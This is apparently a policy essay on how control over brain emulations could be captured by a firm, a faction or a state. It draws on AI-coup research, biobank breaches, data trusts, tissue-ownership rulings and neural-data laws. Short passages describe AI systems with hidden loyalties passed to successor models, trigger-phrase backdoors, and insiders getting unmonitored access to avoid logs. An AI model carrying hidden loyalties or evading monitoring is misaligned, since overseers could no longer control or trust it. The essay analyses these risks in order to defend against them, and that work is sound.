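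This is persuasive as a prediction about an economy but less reassuring about capture, because a captor can tolerate inefficiency, and a police force can still function without learning anything new. Contracts also need a court that the captor doesn't control. And Hanson accepts that copies trained for the same work would find it easier to coordinate, which may be all a coup requires. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Filan, Davidson explained that such small forces can win because soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters need to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded. If a tenth of the forces act and the others wait, the tenth can win.

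In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that whoever has direct access to the computers could end an emulation or read the surface of its thoughts. He sees little advantage in this over bugging every room, since rebels can talk indirectly. He also expects a regime that spends heavily on spies to lose ground to rivals that don't. He worries about a world government, which would have no rivals, and about places that are much easier to defend than to attack. A commenter adds that a host could reset the minds while keeping the results of their research, which would make tyranny easier. Competition between states also works slowly and does little for people already living under a repressive regime.

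At the costs estimated so far nobody could afford Shulman's army, though a ruler could still afford a few loyal copies in senior posts.

### What carries over from AI

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways that AI able to outperform top human experts would make a coup easier. Each changes when the software is a person.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, removing the people who might have refused his orders. Emulations pose almost the same risk, except that their loyalties come from the person scanned rather than from a developer's training. The captor has to find a devoted person, and scanning kills that person. The main remedy works poorly for emulations. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, but nobody can write such rules into an emulated human. A project could choose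 to emulate someone with a strong conscience, but whoever holds the files could choose someone else, or restart the copy from the hour before it refused and put the request differently. Emulations of different people won't form a single bloc, though. *Uploading*, a forum post on ethics and emulation, points out that they would be no more aligned with each other than humans are.

An AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. If it helps to build the next generation of AI, it can pass the loyalty on. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes this from a basic backdoor, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behaviour. Inserting a loyalty into a brain model would be much harder, since Shulman expects most experimental changes to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. But someone could scan a person who is already a spy, and every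 copy would then be a spy too. Emulations don't train their successors, but whoever picks the best-performing copies to become the next template could secretly select for loyalty. The modelling software, like any other software, could also contain an ordinary backdoor.

The third danger is that a few people get sole access to powerful capabilities such as weapons design or hacking. Emulations would be less useful for this than AI because they think at roughly human level. But they would have a particular person's memories, and an interrogator could question a copy, reset it and try again until something worked. Exclusive access may also last longer than it does with AI, because a rival company can train its own model, but nobody else can scan a brain again once it has been scanned.

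### Three captors

A firm could take control without breaking any law. Suppose a cloud company supplies the best tracing software. It gives a scanning laboratory a discount in return for exclusivity, buys the laboratory when its funding runs short, and then obtains the only licence to the rules by which synapses change. It already owns the computers. The remaining independent laboratory can still scan people, but it has no software to build templates with and nowhere to run them. Davidson and colleagues describe frontier AI as close to a natural monopoly, with huge costs up front and low costs for each extra customer, and emulation has the same cost structure. They also doubt that competition law would be enforced fast enough. Complex cases often take years, US law permits a monopoly that doesn't behave anti-competitively, and a chief executive can hide how much they control by spreading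 it across subsidiaries and allies' companies.

A faction starts with the access it already has. Davidson and colleagues regard insiders, especially senior executives, as the biggest security threat to an AI project. An executive can demand unmonitored access on the grounds that monitoring slows the work or creates legal risk, and employees would find it hard to stop him. In an emulation project, he might then have a set of templates copied to a machine that keeps no logs. If he staffed the security office with copies of one loyal colleague, few other people would be there to notice. A group of officers could do the same in a military project without the government's knowledge.

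A state can use its legal powers to control infrastructure on its territory without buying or stealing it. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to direct private companies for national defence, for example by making them fill government orders first. Presidents have also used it for baby formula and California's electricity supply. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes the act as a general-purpose tool of economic intervention for presidents of both parties.

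In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons without human involvement. One lawyer quoted in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) said that the government had never used the law to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), distinguished two possible demands. The government might want the existing model without the contract's limits on its use, which he thought could be argued either way in law,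 or it might order the company to retrain the model without its safeguards, which he considered more extreme. With emulations the first demand would be enough, because a template has no trained-in safeguards to remove and a state that has the file can ignore the contract.

The courts were slow to settle Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. In April an appeals court declined for the time being to suspend the label, although it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). By late August Anthropic had won a ruling in one case, but a narrower case about a different rule was still pending (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 3 September a Pentagon official said the label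 still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). An emulation project under a similar order could win in court long after the state had copied its files.

Control can also be taken gradually. Davidson described to Filan how a head of state can fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and then change the law to give himself more power. Venezuela went from a healthy democracy to what most observers considered an authoritarian state in this way, and it's hard to say exactly when the change happened. A regulator for emulations would be a much smaller institution to capture, and each step might look routine. A government could replace its members as their terms ended, and a firm could hire away its inspectors or become the only laboratory able to do its testing.

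### Five tests

These cases suggest five tests for any ownership or governance design. To illustrate them, imagine an institute that holds the scans and templates of 500 people. It does the scanning in its own building, licenses modelling software from one company and rents computers from a cloud company in the same country. Starting a copy requires four votes from the institute's seven-member board.

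The first test is the size of the smallest capturing coalition, the fewest parties who could take control by any route if they agreed. At the institute it appears to be four. But if the chair can dismiss two of the other board members, they will probably vote as he wishes. He then has three votes and needs only one more person, which makes a coalition of two. Two administrators who hold the storage passwords could also bypass the board by taking the files. They would need a cloud company to run files of the present size, which makes three parties. If engineers compress the templates to fit on a couple of servers, the administrators won't need anyone else. Ending the chair's power to dismiss members would then raise the number on the board route to four, but two people could still capture the institute.

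The next question is whether anyone can reverse a breach. A court can cancel a sale or reinstate a director, and a host can shut down an unauthorised copy, but nobody can recall a file once a thief has duplicated it or restore a copy that someone deleted without saving. The institute could recover its rented computers and perhaps its software licence, but not the secrecy of its scans. A design therefore needs to address scans, software and hosting separately.

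Outsiders, meaning anyone the captor can't dismiss or silence, also have to notice a takeover early enough to act before it becomes irreversible. The cloud company would see tens of thousands of chips become busy, but it might not know whose mind was running on them. Someone who duplicated the scans inside the institute might leave no trace outside it. An annual audit helps against a firm that takes five years to buy up the industry, but it is nearly useless against an administrator who can take control in one night.

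The fourth test is whether somebody can quietly amend the rules. Davidson and colleagues note that company policies are easier to adopt and drop than laws. If the institute's board can rewrite its voting rule by the same four votes at an unannounced meeting, the chair and one ally can abolish the rule. They could also keep the rule and change a definition. If a paused emulation no longer counted as a copy, for instance, the board could build up thousands of them without a vote. A design does better if changes need an outside party's consent before they take effect.

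Finally, the design has to survive an order from the state where it is based. The test is to assume that officials arrive with an order that looks lawful and forbids the staff to talk about it, then work out what the staff could physically hand over. Davidson and colleagues placed some hope in contracts, arguing that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. Less than a year later, the Pentagon threatened to override such terms. A right to go to court passes this test only if the court would freeze the order while it heard the case. The institute fails because its building, files and rented computers are all in one country, whose government can command everyone involved and so could take control without any partners.

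## Holding brain scans in biobanks and data trusts

The closest real counterpart to the imagined institute with its 500 scans is a biobank, a collection of tissue samples and health data that many researchers share. Legal scholars have also proposed data trusts, in which trustees hold rights over people's data and owe those people a strict legal duty. Nobody designed either for emulation, and both cover only stored scans and templates. Even a perfectly run biobank or data trust would not stop a single firm from owning the modelling software and all the computers.

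A custodian of scans might have to last longer than most companies do. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains in the hope of reviving them. Most thought that freezing a whole mammal and bringing it back was decades away, and they rated emulation as the revival method likely to come first. The respondents were enthusiasts, and fewer than half of those invited replied. But brains already in storage would have to wait out those decades, and custodians do fail. In the 1970s a Californian cryonics society ran short of money, and bodies in its vault at Chatsworth thawed.

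### UK Biobank's rules

UK Biobank, a charity, recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health, gave samples and let the charity follow their medical records. They also agreed that academic and commercial researchers anywhere could use the data for health-related research in the public interest. Under this arrangement, called broad consent, the donor agrees once to a kind of use, and somebody else later decides which projects fit. UK law now specifies when consent can cover broader areas of research, according to *The research, archiving and statistics provisions* (2026), guidance from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator.

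At UK Biobank, an Access Committee led by the board decides who can use the data, following a process described in the oversight report UK Biobank (2026) published in June. Staff check that applicants are genuine researchers and are not under sanctions, and an Oxford ethics centre reviews the applications. The committee can refer difficult ones to an ethics panel or a panel of participants. The researchers' institution then signs a non-negotiable three-year contract that forbids passing the data on and requires deleting it when the project ends. Before releasing anything, UK Biobank removes names, addresses and NHS numbers, leaves out rare occupations and blurs the faces in brain MRI images.

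Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Their options range from no further contact to ending all future use and having their data and samples deleted. About 2,000 have withdrawn completely since recruitment, and another 57,000 have died and can no longer do so.

From 2012 approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data, and more than 4,000 projects had done so by mid-2024. The whole-genome files run to petabytes, so researchers had to analyse those on a cloud platform instead, built by an American software company and running on servers in Britain. In 2024 UK Biobank moved nearly all its other data onto the platform as well. A scan custodian could do the same, letting approved users run an emulation inside its system and take away only the results.

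### How the data got out

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that somebody was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the biobank. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that anyone can download, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one described records for all 500,000 participants. *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China's Alibaba After Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported the technology minister's statement to Parliament nine days after the warning.

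According to the scientist in charge of the project, a postgraduate at a Chinese hospital had borrowed a colleague's login, and a temporary employee at another hospital had done much the same. No one had hacked the platform, which stopped users from downloading the original files but let them export their own results without anyone checking them. UK Biobank thinks the sellers altered the data and exported it as results. It believes no one bought any, though its contractor obtained an extract from one listing.

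The contract gave UK Biobank the right to demand deletion and to ban the hospitals, and it did both, but it could not verify most of what the hospitals told it. The older downloads are a bigger problem, because about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the change of policy and about 700 have never confirmed deleting it. Some researchers had also accidentally published participants' data along with their analysis code. The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* noted that a March investigation had already found such leaks dozens of times on the code-sharing site GitHub. The headline appears to be wrong about the genomes, since the oversight report describes tables of health records and says nobody could ever download the genome sequences.

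UK Biobank did badly at detecting problems when judged by the tests used for the imagined institute. Its own monitoring missed every listing, and the full board learned of the problem a week after the tip-off. Many participants found out from the news. One person with a borrowed password was enough to take the data. All five members of the investigating committee came from UK Biobank's existing committees, although they hired an independent risk expert.

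Some of UK Biobank's safeguards did work. Once the government asked, the biobank shut every researcher out of its platform in a day, which it could not have done with files they had already downloaded. NHS England had also insisted that family doctors' records stay off the platform until someone was checking the files that left it. The biobank's own rules lacked this safeguard, but NHS England could impose it because it controlled records the biobank wanted. An emulation project could give a similar veto to whoever supplies its software or computers, provided that the supplier isn't under the same control as the project.

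UK Biobank estimates that checking by hand at this scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it does not expect automated checks until 2027. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* described a phased return with manual checks, two-factor logins and automatic timeouts, subject to approval from the bodies that control the health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a December briefing on what they will be able to take off the platform.

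With emulations, the check would be even harder. The oversight report warns that an AI model trained on participants' records might later reproduce them. Similarly, a user who could question an emulation for long enough might train an imitation of it and export the imitation as a research result.

By 22 May, only 276 of the roughly 425,000 participants UK Biobank could contact had asked to withdraw, and 158 had confirmed it. Earlier press reports about insurance companies using the data had prompted 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China had prompted 166. These low numbers may reflect trust, or they may mean that withdrawal puts little pressure on a custodian. In either case, a board that wanted to misuse the data could probably withstand this many withdrawals.

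### What a trustee owes

Delacroix and Lawrence, in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), propose that people pool their legal rights over their data and hand them to independent trustees, who would negotiate with companies and researchers on their behalf. Unlike parties to a contract, who may pursue their own interests within its terms, trustees must not let their interests conflict with those of the people they serve. They can take a fee but cannot otherwise profit from the trust.

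Trusts are also enforced differently. A trustee who is sued has to show that they acted loyally and prudently, whereas a person suing for ordinary negligence has to prove carelessness. A court can supervise the trust and step in on the beneficiaries' behalf. UK Biobank's contracts bind researchers to UK Biobank, but a trust would bind the custodian itself to the donors.

Delacroix and Lawrence reject proposals to impose this kind of duty on the companies that collect data. They argue that a company that must maximize the value of its data for shareholders cannot also be wholly loyal to the people described in it, just as a doctor who earns commission on prescriptions cannot be wholly loyal to patients. For emulations, this would rule out letting the scanning laboratory or the cloud host act as trustee.

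One proposal is to have many trusts with different terms, so that one might favour medical research and others caution or income, and people could switch between them. For switching to work, trustees need to be able to move data and have it erased. They could set the terms and leave the data with a commercial supplier, but a dishonest supplier could still copy the files.

Delacroix and Lawrence argue that data can be held in trust because what a trustee holds is a right, such as the claim against a bank that comes with a bank account. They were replying to a report commissioned by the Open Data Institute, which said data can't be held in trust because it isn't property. Their argument seems correct, but it leaves the question of which rights a scan donor has to give. They rely on rights under European data protection law to obtain, move and erase personal data, and they acknowledge that the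 law did not let people transfer these rights to a trustee. The rights also belong only to the living, and a donor is dead before the scanning starts. A trust for scans would need other assets, such as ownership of the disks and a contractual say over who may run the file, or a new right that survives the donor.

Delacroix and Lawrence leave open what happens when a trustee cannot pay for the harm caused by careless management. They ask whether trustees should carry insurance, and who would pay for it. An insurer would probably struggle to price the theft of a brain scan that could be run as a person.

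### When a custodian is sold

The American company 23andMe sold DNA tests to the public and kept the results of more than 15 million customers. It filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, less than two years after hackers obtained information on about 6.9 million people. The company had disclosed in its privacy policy that a bankruptcy could transfer customers' data to a new owner.

The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million for 23andMe. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, or roughly $20 a customer. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the company could not sell genetic data without each customer's explicit consent. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies, including the right to delete data and leave research, and to set up a privacy advisory board.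 It also agreed to limits on passing the data to anyone who would not adopt the same policies. Several states, including California, still objected, but the judge approved the sale in June 2025 and it closed in July.

About 1.9 million customers had asked for deletion by then. The system worked reasonably well for them because they were alive, had heard the news and had a simple way to make the request. Everyone else got a new custodian they had not chosen. A non-profit with a public promise is arguably a better owner than many alternatives, but the auction also returned the collection to an organisation founded by the person who had run the failed company. If a hostile bidder had offered more and made the same promises, it isn't clear that the court would have had grounds to refuse.

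In 1998 Iceland's parliament authorised a database of the whole population's medical records, but it was never built. In 2000 the government gave a 12-year licence for it to one company, deCODE genetics. The plan presumed consent, so records would go in unless people opted out, and some 20,000 did. A young woman asked to keep her dead father's records out, and the authorities refused. In November 2003 the Supreme Court ruled for her, holding that she had an interest of her own because his records could reveal her inherited traits. The court also found that the 1998 act did not protect privacy well enough, and that supervision by public bodies could not make up for rules missing from the statute.

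That ruling is the most encouraging precedent here. One relative stopped a state-backed monopoly before it had the data, because the dispute reached a court early and the court based its decision on the wording of the statute. A brain scan would contain far more about other people than a medical record does, because it would include the donor's memories of them.

DeCODE meanwhile built a large collection from volunteers who did consent. It went bankrupt in 2009, investors bought the business early in 2010, and the American drug company Amgen bought it for $415 million in 2012. The volunteers had agreed to research by an Icelandic company, and a multinational was able to take over that company without any change to their consent forms.

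### When the police or the state want access

Swedish hospitals take a blood spot from almost every newborn to test for rare diseases, and a biobank in Stockholm has kept the spots since 1975. After a man murdered the foreign minister, Anna Lindh, in 2003, the police obtained a suspect's sample from the biobank and matched his DNA to the crime. A little over a year later, after the Indian Ocean tsunami, parliament temporarily changed the law so that the samples could help identify Swedish victims. Both uses had wide sympathy, but they were added very quickly and parents had not agreed to either when they allowed the samples to be taken.

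Something similar happened to GEDmatch, a free American genealogy site. In 2018 California police used it to find relatives of the man they later arrested as the Golden State Killer. Delacroix and Lawrence note that people who upload their DNA for family history may become informants on their relatives without knowing it. GEDmatch responded to complaints in 2019 by limiting police searches to the profiles of users who had agreed. Within months a Florida judge had signed a warrant for the whole database, and the site complied. That December its owners sold it to a company that makes forensic DNA equipment.

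UK Biobank's founding framework commits it to resist police access unless a court orders it. This is about as much as any private custodian can promise. A trustee's duty of loyalty might oblige them to fight the order, but a trustee who loses must obey it. Delacroix and Lawrence mention that a trust could choose which country to keep its servers in. This would put the files beyond one government's direct reach but within another's.

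### Where the analogy breaks

Biobanks protect donors mostly by removing their identities from the data. In the 2026 breach, UK Biobank could reassure people that the sellers had no names or addresses, and that it knew of no participant whom an outsider had identified without the participant's help. A working brain scan would contain the person's name and everything else they remembered. Technicians can blur a face in an MRI image, but a brain scan stripped of identifying information would no longer run. Even a secure platform doesn't make data anonymous, according to the regulator's draft guidance, as summarised in Mondaq's *ICO Consults On Draft Guidance On Anonymisation And Pseudonymisation For Research* (2026).

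Biobanks also tolerate leaks because the harm from each one is limited. If a stolen table of diagnoses circulates for ten years, somebody may lose a job or an insurance policy. The harm from a stolen scan has no such limit, because the thief can keep restarting the person. If the data were scans, that person could be running at any of the 700 institutions that haven't confirmed deletion. UK Biobank plans to recover as much of the downloaded data as possible and audit the result by risk. For scans, recovering anything less than all the data would leave donors exposed permanently. Encryption would help only as long as no one person could unlock the files.

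Withdrawal also means something different for a brain scan. When a participant leaves a biobank of 500,000 people, they lose nothing and the biobank loses one record. The donor of a brain scan can no longer withdraw, so the decision passes to the copies. If one copy of a template asks to be withdrawn and another wants to go on living, the custodian can't satisfy both by deleting the file. If the custodian deletes it while copies are running, those copies continue without a backup, on computers that somebody else may own. If the custodian also orders the host to stop them, it may be ordering a killing. A trustee would owe loyalty to people with opposed interests, even if they were the same person a week earlier.

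Biobanks also aim to share data with as many good researchers as possible, and more than 20,000 people use UK Biobank's platform. Its committee checks whether a project is health research in the public interest, but the review does not cover how many copies of a brain a user will start, how long they will run, or whether they have agreed. A scan custodian could keep the committee and the contract, but it would have to refuse access by default instead of granting it.

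### One scan and three custodians

Suppose a retired judge agrees in 2050 that a laboratory may scan her brain after her death, for medical research only. Any custodian would probably keep only the disks with the traced wiring, because the raw images cost too much to store. In 2065 her custodian runs out of money.

If a company holds the brain scan of a judge who has been dead for years, her protection is a consent form and a privacy policy, and the policy may not protect much. *Tech oligarchs on the brain*, an editorial in a Norwegian medical journal, cites a 2024 survey of 30 American neurotechnology companies in which 29 set no limit on the neural data they could collect and only one restricted its resale. If the company has borrowed against everything it owns and goes bankrupt, whoever runs the bankruptcy is supposed to get a good price for the creditors. The scan may be one of the company's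 most valuable assets because nobody can scan her again. A bidder who already owns a data centre and a modelling licence can offer the most because it can start using the scan at once, so the auction tends to give one owner the scan, the software and the computers. State officials may object and may obtain promises from the buyer, but a court may not let a copy of the judge speak.

A charity has no shareholders to pay, and its board must use the scans for the charity's purposes. If the board expects trouble, it can transfer the collection to another charity. The regulator can investigate, but it depends heavily on what the charity reports. UK Biobank filed its serious incident report the day after a minister told Parliament about the incident. The scans are more vulnerable if the charity becomes insolvent before the board acts. In English law, a liquidator can generally sell a charitable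 company's own property to pay its debts, but not property it holds on a separate trust. Whether a scan is protected could then depend on the wording of a donation form signed decades earlier. A charity could also be captured without insolvency if friendly directors gradually filled the board and then decided that a defence contract counts as medical research.

Under a trust, three trustees who have no stake in the laboratory own the disks, and the trust deed limits what anyone may do with the scan. If the trustees act through a company and that company fails, its creditors can't take the scan, because the company only held it in trust, and a court can appoint a new trustee. Private trustees must usually agree unanimously, so one honest trustee can block a sale, but this doesn't stop a technician from copying the disks.

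The trust can still run out of money. Trustees are entitled to recover proper expenses from the trust's property, and unpaid suppliers can sometimes claim through them. If the trust owns only the judge's scan, the scan is the only asset that could be used to pay the electricity bill. The trust would therefore need an endowment from the start. It would also need somebody able to take the trustees to court. The judge could name her children as beneficiaries, much as Delacroix and Lawrence imagine a person placing genetic data in trust for relatives, but her children may want the money from selling the scan. In Jersey she could instead set up a trust for a stated purpose and appoint an enforcer to hold the trustees to it.

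She could also tell the trustees to destroy the file if the money ran out. That would prevent a sale, and it would be a sensible clause for a collection of blood samples. But if copies of her had been running for ten years, the trustees would be destroying the only backup of people they knew, and they would probably ask a court to excuse them from doing it.

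## Legal rights over one's own scan

The judge's trustees can enforce only the terms she wrote and whatever the law adds to them. Another approach is to give people strong legal rights over their own scans, so that anyone who wants to control many emulations has to persuade many people or beat them in court.

The law would have to distinguish three claims. While the judge is alive, she has a privacy claim over data about her, including any recordings the laboratory makes of her brain activity. Someone also has an ownership claim over the scan itself, meaning the disks and the use of their contents. After her death, the claimant could be her heirs, a trustee or the laboratory. A running copy of her may have a personhood claim, meaning a claim that nobody may own, copy or edit it. Privacy and ownership law developed around consumer data and human tissue, so it applies to emulations only by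 analogy. Philosophers and lawyers have discussed personhood for emulations directly, but no country has legislated for it.

### Rights that can be sold, paid for or never given up

How well a right protects its holder depends on how others can obtain it. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes three kinds of protection that lawyers still use to classify rights. Under a property rule, others must buy what you have at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your consent if they pay a price set by a court or another public body. If a right is inalienable, the law forbids its sale even when both sides want it. The same house can fall under all three rules. Its owner can refuse a private buyer, must accept the official valuation if the government takes the land, and cannot make a binding sale while drunk.

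If a property rule protected the judge's scan, she could refuse every offer. But if she accepted even one, the buyer could resell the right to someone she would have refused. A rich firm could legally collect a thousand scans this way.

Under a liability rule, a host could run copies of anyone and pay for them afterwards. Suppose the courts set the fee at $200 an hour, about what a senior professional costs. With hosting at $40,000 an hour, the fee would add half a per cent to the bill, too little to deter a host. If hosting fell to $40 an hour, the same fee would make a copy six times as expensive to run, so compensation might then restrain firms. It would not restrain a state that sets the fee itself, or a faction that runs copies in secret and pays nothing.

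Calabresi and Melamed's main reason for forbidding a sale is harm to third parties. Their example is a landowner who wants to sell to a polluter. The neighbours might together be willing to pay him more not to sell, but there are thousands of them, each hoping that the others will pay, so they never make the offer. Barring the sale can then be the most efficient solution. A donor who sells a template to someone planning a coup creates the same problem on a larger scale, because the people who would live under the new regime have no practical way to outbid the plotters.

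They also allow for people who want to bind themselves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast, and for harms that no court can price, such as the distress of seeing others enslaved. They warn that bans on sale make some people poorer, and that those who gain may have pushed for the ban for that reason. A ban on selling scans would take money from poor donors' families, and could benefit a laboratory that already held its scans and wanted no competitors.

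### What courts have decided about tissue

In 1976 surgeons at a University of California hospital removed the spleen of John Moore, a leukaemia patient from Seattle. Moore later alleged that his doctor, David Golde, had arranged before the operation to take part of the spleen for research without telling him. For seven years Moore travelled back to Los Angeles to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde told him that his health required it. From Moore's cells Golde grew a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and the university patented the cell line in 1984. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

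In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California let Moore sue his doctor, Golde, for hiding his interest in Moore's cells, but did not let him sue any of the defendants for taking his property. Only Golde owed Moore a duty to disclose, because he was Moore's doctor. The other defendants could be liable only if they were legally responsible for Golde's conduct. A technician who scans a dead stranger's brain, or a company that later buys the scan, would be even less likely to owe such a duty.

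Some of the court's reasoning would help a scan donor. Moore had argued that his genetic material was more essential to him than his name or face. The judges replied that the substances the researchers wanted have the same structure in everyone, and that the genes for them were no more unique to Moore than the number of vertebrae in his spine. That reply would not apply to a brain scan, which is valuable because it records one particular person.

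Other parts of the ruling would help the laboratory. The court treated the patented cell line as distinct from the cells in Moore's body because producing the line took skill and effort. A company that had spent years tracing a brain and fitting its rules could argue that the template, too, was its own work. The court also expected medical research to suffer if Moore still owned his cells, because he could then sue everyone who ever received them, including researchers who did not know how Golde had obtained them. The donor of a brain scan would need this kind of claim, one that follows the file to every later holder. The judges left the legislature to decide whether to allow claims like Moore's, and they declined to rule that removed cells can never be property.

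Donors did no better when they acted together. William Catalona, a surgeon at Washington University in St Louis, helped build a collection of samples from more than 30,000 participants in prostate cancer research. When he left for a post in Chicago in 2003, he asked donors to sign a form requesting that their samples be sent to him, and about 6,000 did. In *Washington University v. William J. Catalona, M.D.* (2007), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit held that the donors had given their samples to the university as gifts. They could withdraw and stop further research on their samples, and some consent forms let them ask for the samples to be destroyed, but they could not choose who held them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

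A donor with these rights could not move her scan out of a captured institution. She could only have it destroyed, and if copies of her were running, they might not want that. The ruling depended on the wording of the consent forms and on Missouri's law of gifts. A form that kept the right to transfer the scan, and named someone to exercise that right after the donor's death, might lead to a different result.

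The family of Henrietta Lacks has had more success by asking for money. In 1951, the year she died, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her tumour without telling her, and these became the first human cells to keep growing in the laboratory. In 2021 her estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific for profiting unjustly from the cells. According to Chemistry World, the estate wanted all the net profit and a permanent ban on using the cells without its permission. The parties settled in 2023 on confidential terms (Fortune, 2023).

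Novartis settled a similar suit in February 2026, also confidentially. Cases against Ultragenyx and Viatris were still active then, according to *The immortal life of Henrietta Lacks lawsuits gets a bit shorter* (Witte, 2026). The year before, a federal judge in Maryland had refused to dismiss claims as filed too late, according to Greene's *Novartis règle discrètement le litige concernant Henrietta Lacks*.

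Encouragingly, an estate can still get companies to settle more than 70 years after the cells were taken. But the settlements set no precedent, and outsiders cannot tell whether any company accepted limits on its use of the cells. If the companies only paid, the estate has in effect negotiated a liability rule for itself. Laboratories around the world hold the cells, so no agreement with one company could recall them.

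### Laws on neural data

Several governments have written rules specifically for brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and information from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who championed the change, then sued Emotiv, an American company whose headset records the brain's electrical activity. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that the data it kept for research was anonymous. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data, because using it for research required his express consent.

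Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. In Colorado a company generally needs consent before it processes such data, while Californians can tell a company to limit its use of the data. Connecticut's version took effect on 1 July 2026. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy.

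State neural data laws suit headsets much better than emulations. California and Connecticut define neural data as information from measuring the activity of the nervous system. A scan of a preserved brain measures structure, so it appears to fall outside both definitions. Colorado also protects a wider class of biological data that could include the make-up of a brain, but only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. These laws protect consumers, and a dead donor would probably not count as one in any of the three states.

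The laws would still cover recordings that a laboratory makes during the donor's life to work out how her neurons fire. Having those deleted might make a template built from her brain less accurate, but the laboratory could still build it. The California and Colorado acts also largely exempt government agencies, so they would do little to stop a state from capturing emulation. Chile's amendment is stronger in this respect because it is part of the constitution, so an ordinary majority cannot remove it. Legislators could extend any of these laws to brain structure and to the dead by adding a few words, but nobody seems to have had a reason to do so yet.

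### What a copy might claim

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, surveyed the ethical problems of emulating animals and people. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said it was better to assume that human emulations have rights than to assume they don't. The law would then have to decide, he said, whether a contract binds both the person who made it and a copy he later makes of himself. It would also have to decide whether copies share the blame for what the original did, whether they are all still married, whether they begin with equal shares of his property, and whether a backup that nobody has started gets a share.

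Voting worried him because anyone who can copy people cheaply could rig an election by creating extra voters. At present estimates, running one copy for all of election day would cost nearly $1 million, but at $40 an hour it would cost less than $1,000. A government could prevent this fraud by giving all copies of one person a single shared vote, but copies that had lived apart for ten years would reasonably object. If every copy got its own vote, the government would have to ration copying, and hosts would have a reason to hide unlicensed copies.

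Property raises a similar problem. If copies divide the original's wealth equally, a host could start 99 loyal copies of a shareholder and leave the first copy with one per cent of that person's shares.

*The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) compares the legal positions an emulation might occupy. If the law treated it as property, its owner could freeze, rewind or erase it. It could also have a status like that of livestock, with some protection from harm but no say over its own life. Or it could be a person. If the law treated it as the *same* person as the original, there would be no inheritance, because legally nobody would have died. Muzyka thought this would be an outstanding opportunity for chief executives. The same rule would also let a founder or a ruler keep a post indefinitely.

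His alternative is to treat the emulation as an adult descendant, with its own name and full responsibility for its actions, but without the original's patents, copyrights or board seats. This seems clearly better for preventing capture, because a copy of a dead president would have no more claim to the office than the president's adult child would.

Courts would also need a way to decide which pieces of software are people. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) expect companies to sell emulations of different quality at different prices, and they call for a framework of legal and ethical standards that would recommend a minimum set of tests. Any threshold for personhood gives hosts a reason to keep copies below it. A company could leave out enough detail that a copy failed the test but could still do its job, and then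 claim to own it. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 already passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence or inanimate objects as legal persons, and a court there would have to decide whether an emulation was either.

### One willing donor

Giving everyone a veto over the use of their own scan is a weak defence against concentrated power, because a captor would need only a few people's permission. An army or a police force could be made up of copies of one devoted volunteer. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred people, because an employer who can copy the best worker for a job has no need of the second best. Even if only one adult in a million agreed to a scan, there would be about 6,000 templates worldwide, including more than 50 from Britain.

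A veto therefore protects the person who uses it but has little effect on who holds power. It is most useful when a captor wants a particular person, such as a dissident with secrets or a scientist with rare skills. Her refusal would stop a law-abiding firm and give her family grounds to sue a firm that ignored it. A state could still obtain her brain by ordering a post-mortem, or take it without any legal order.

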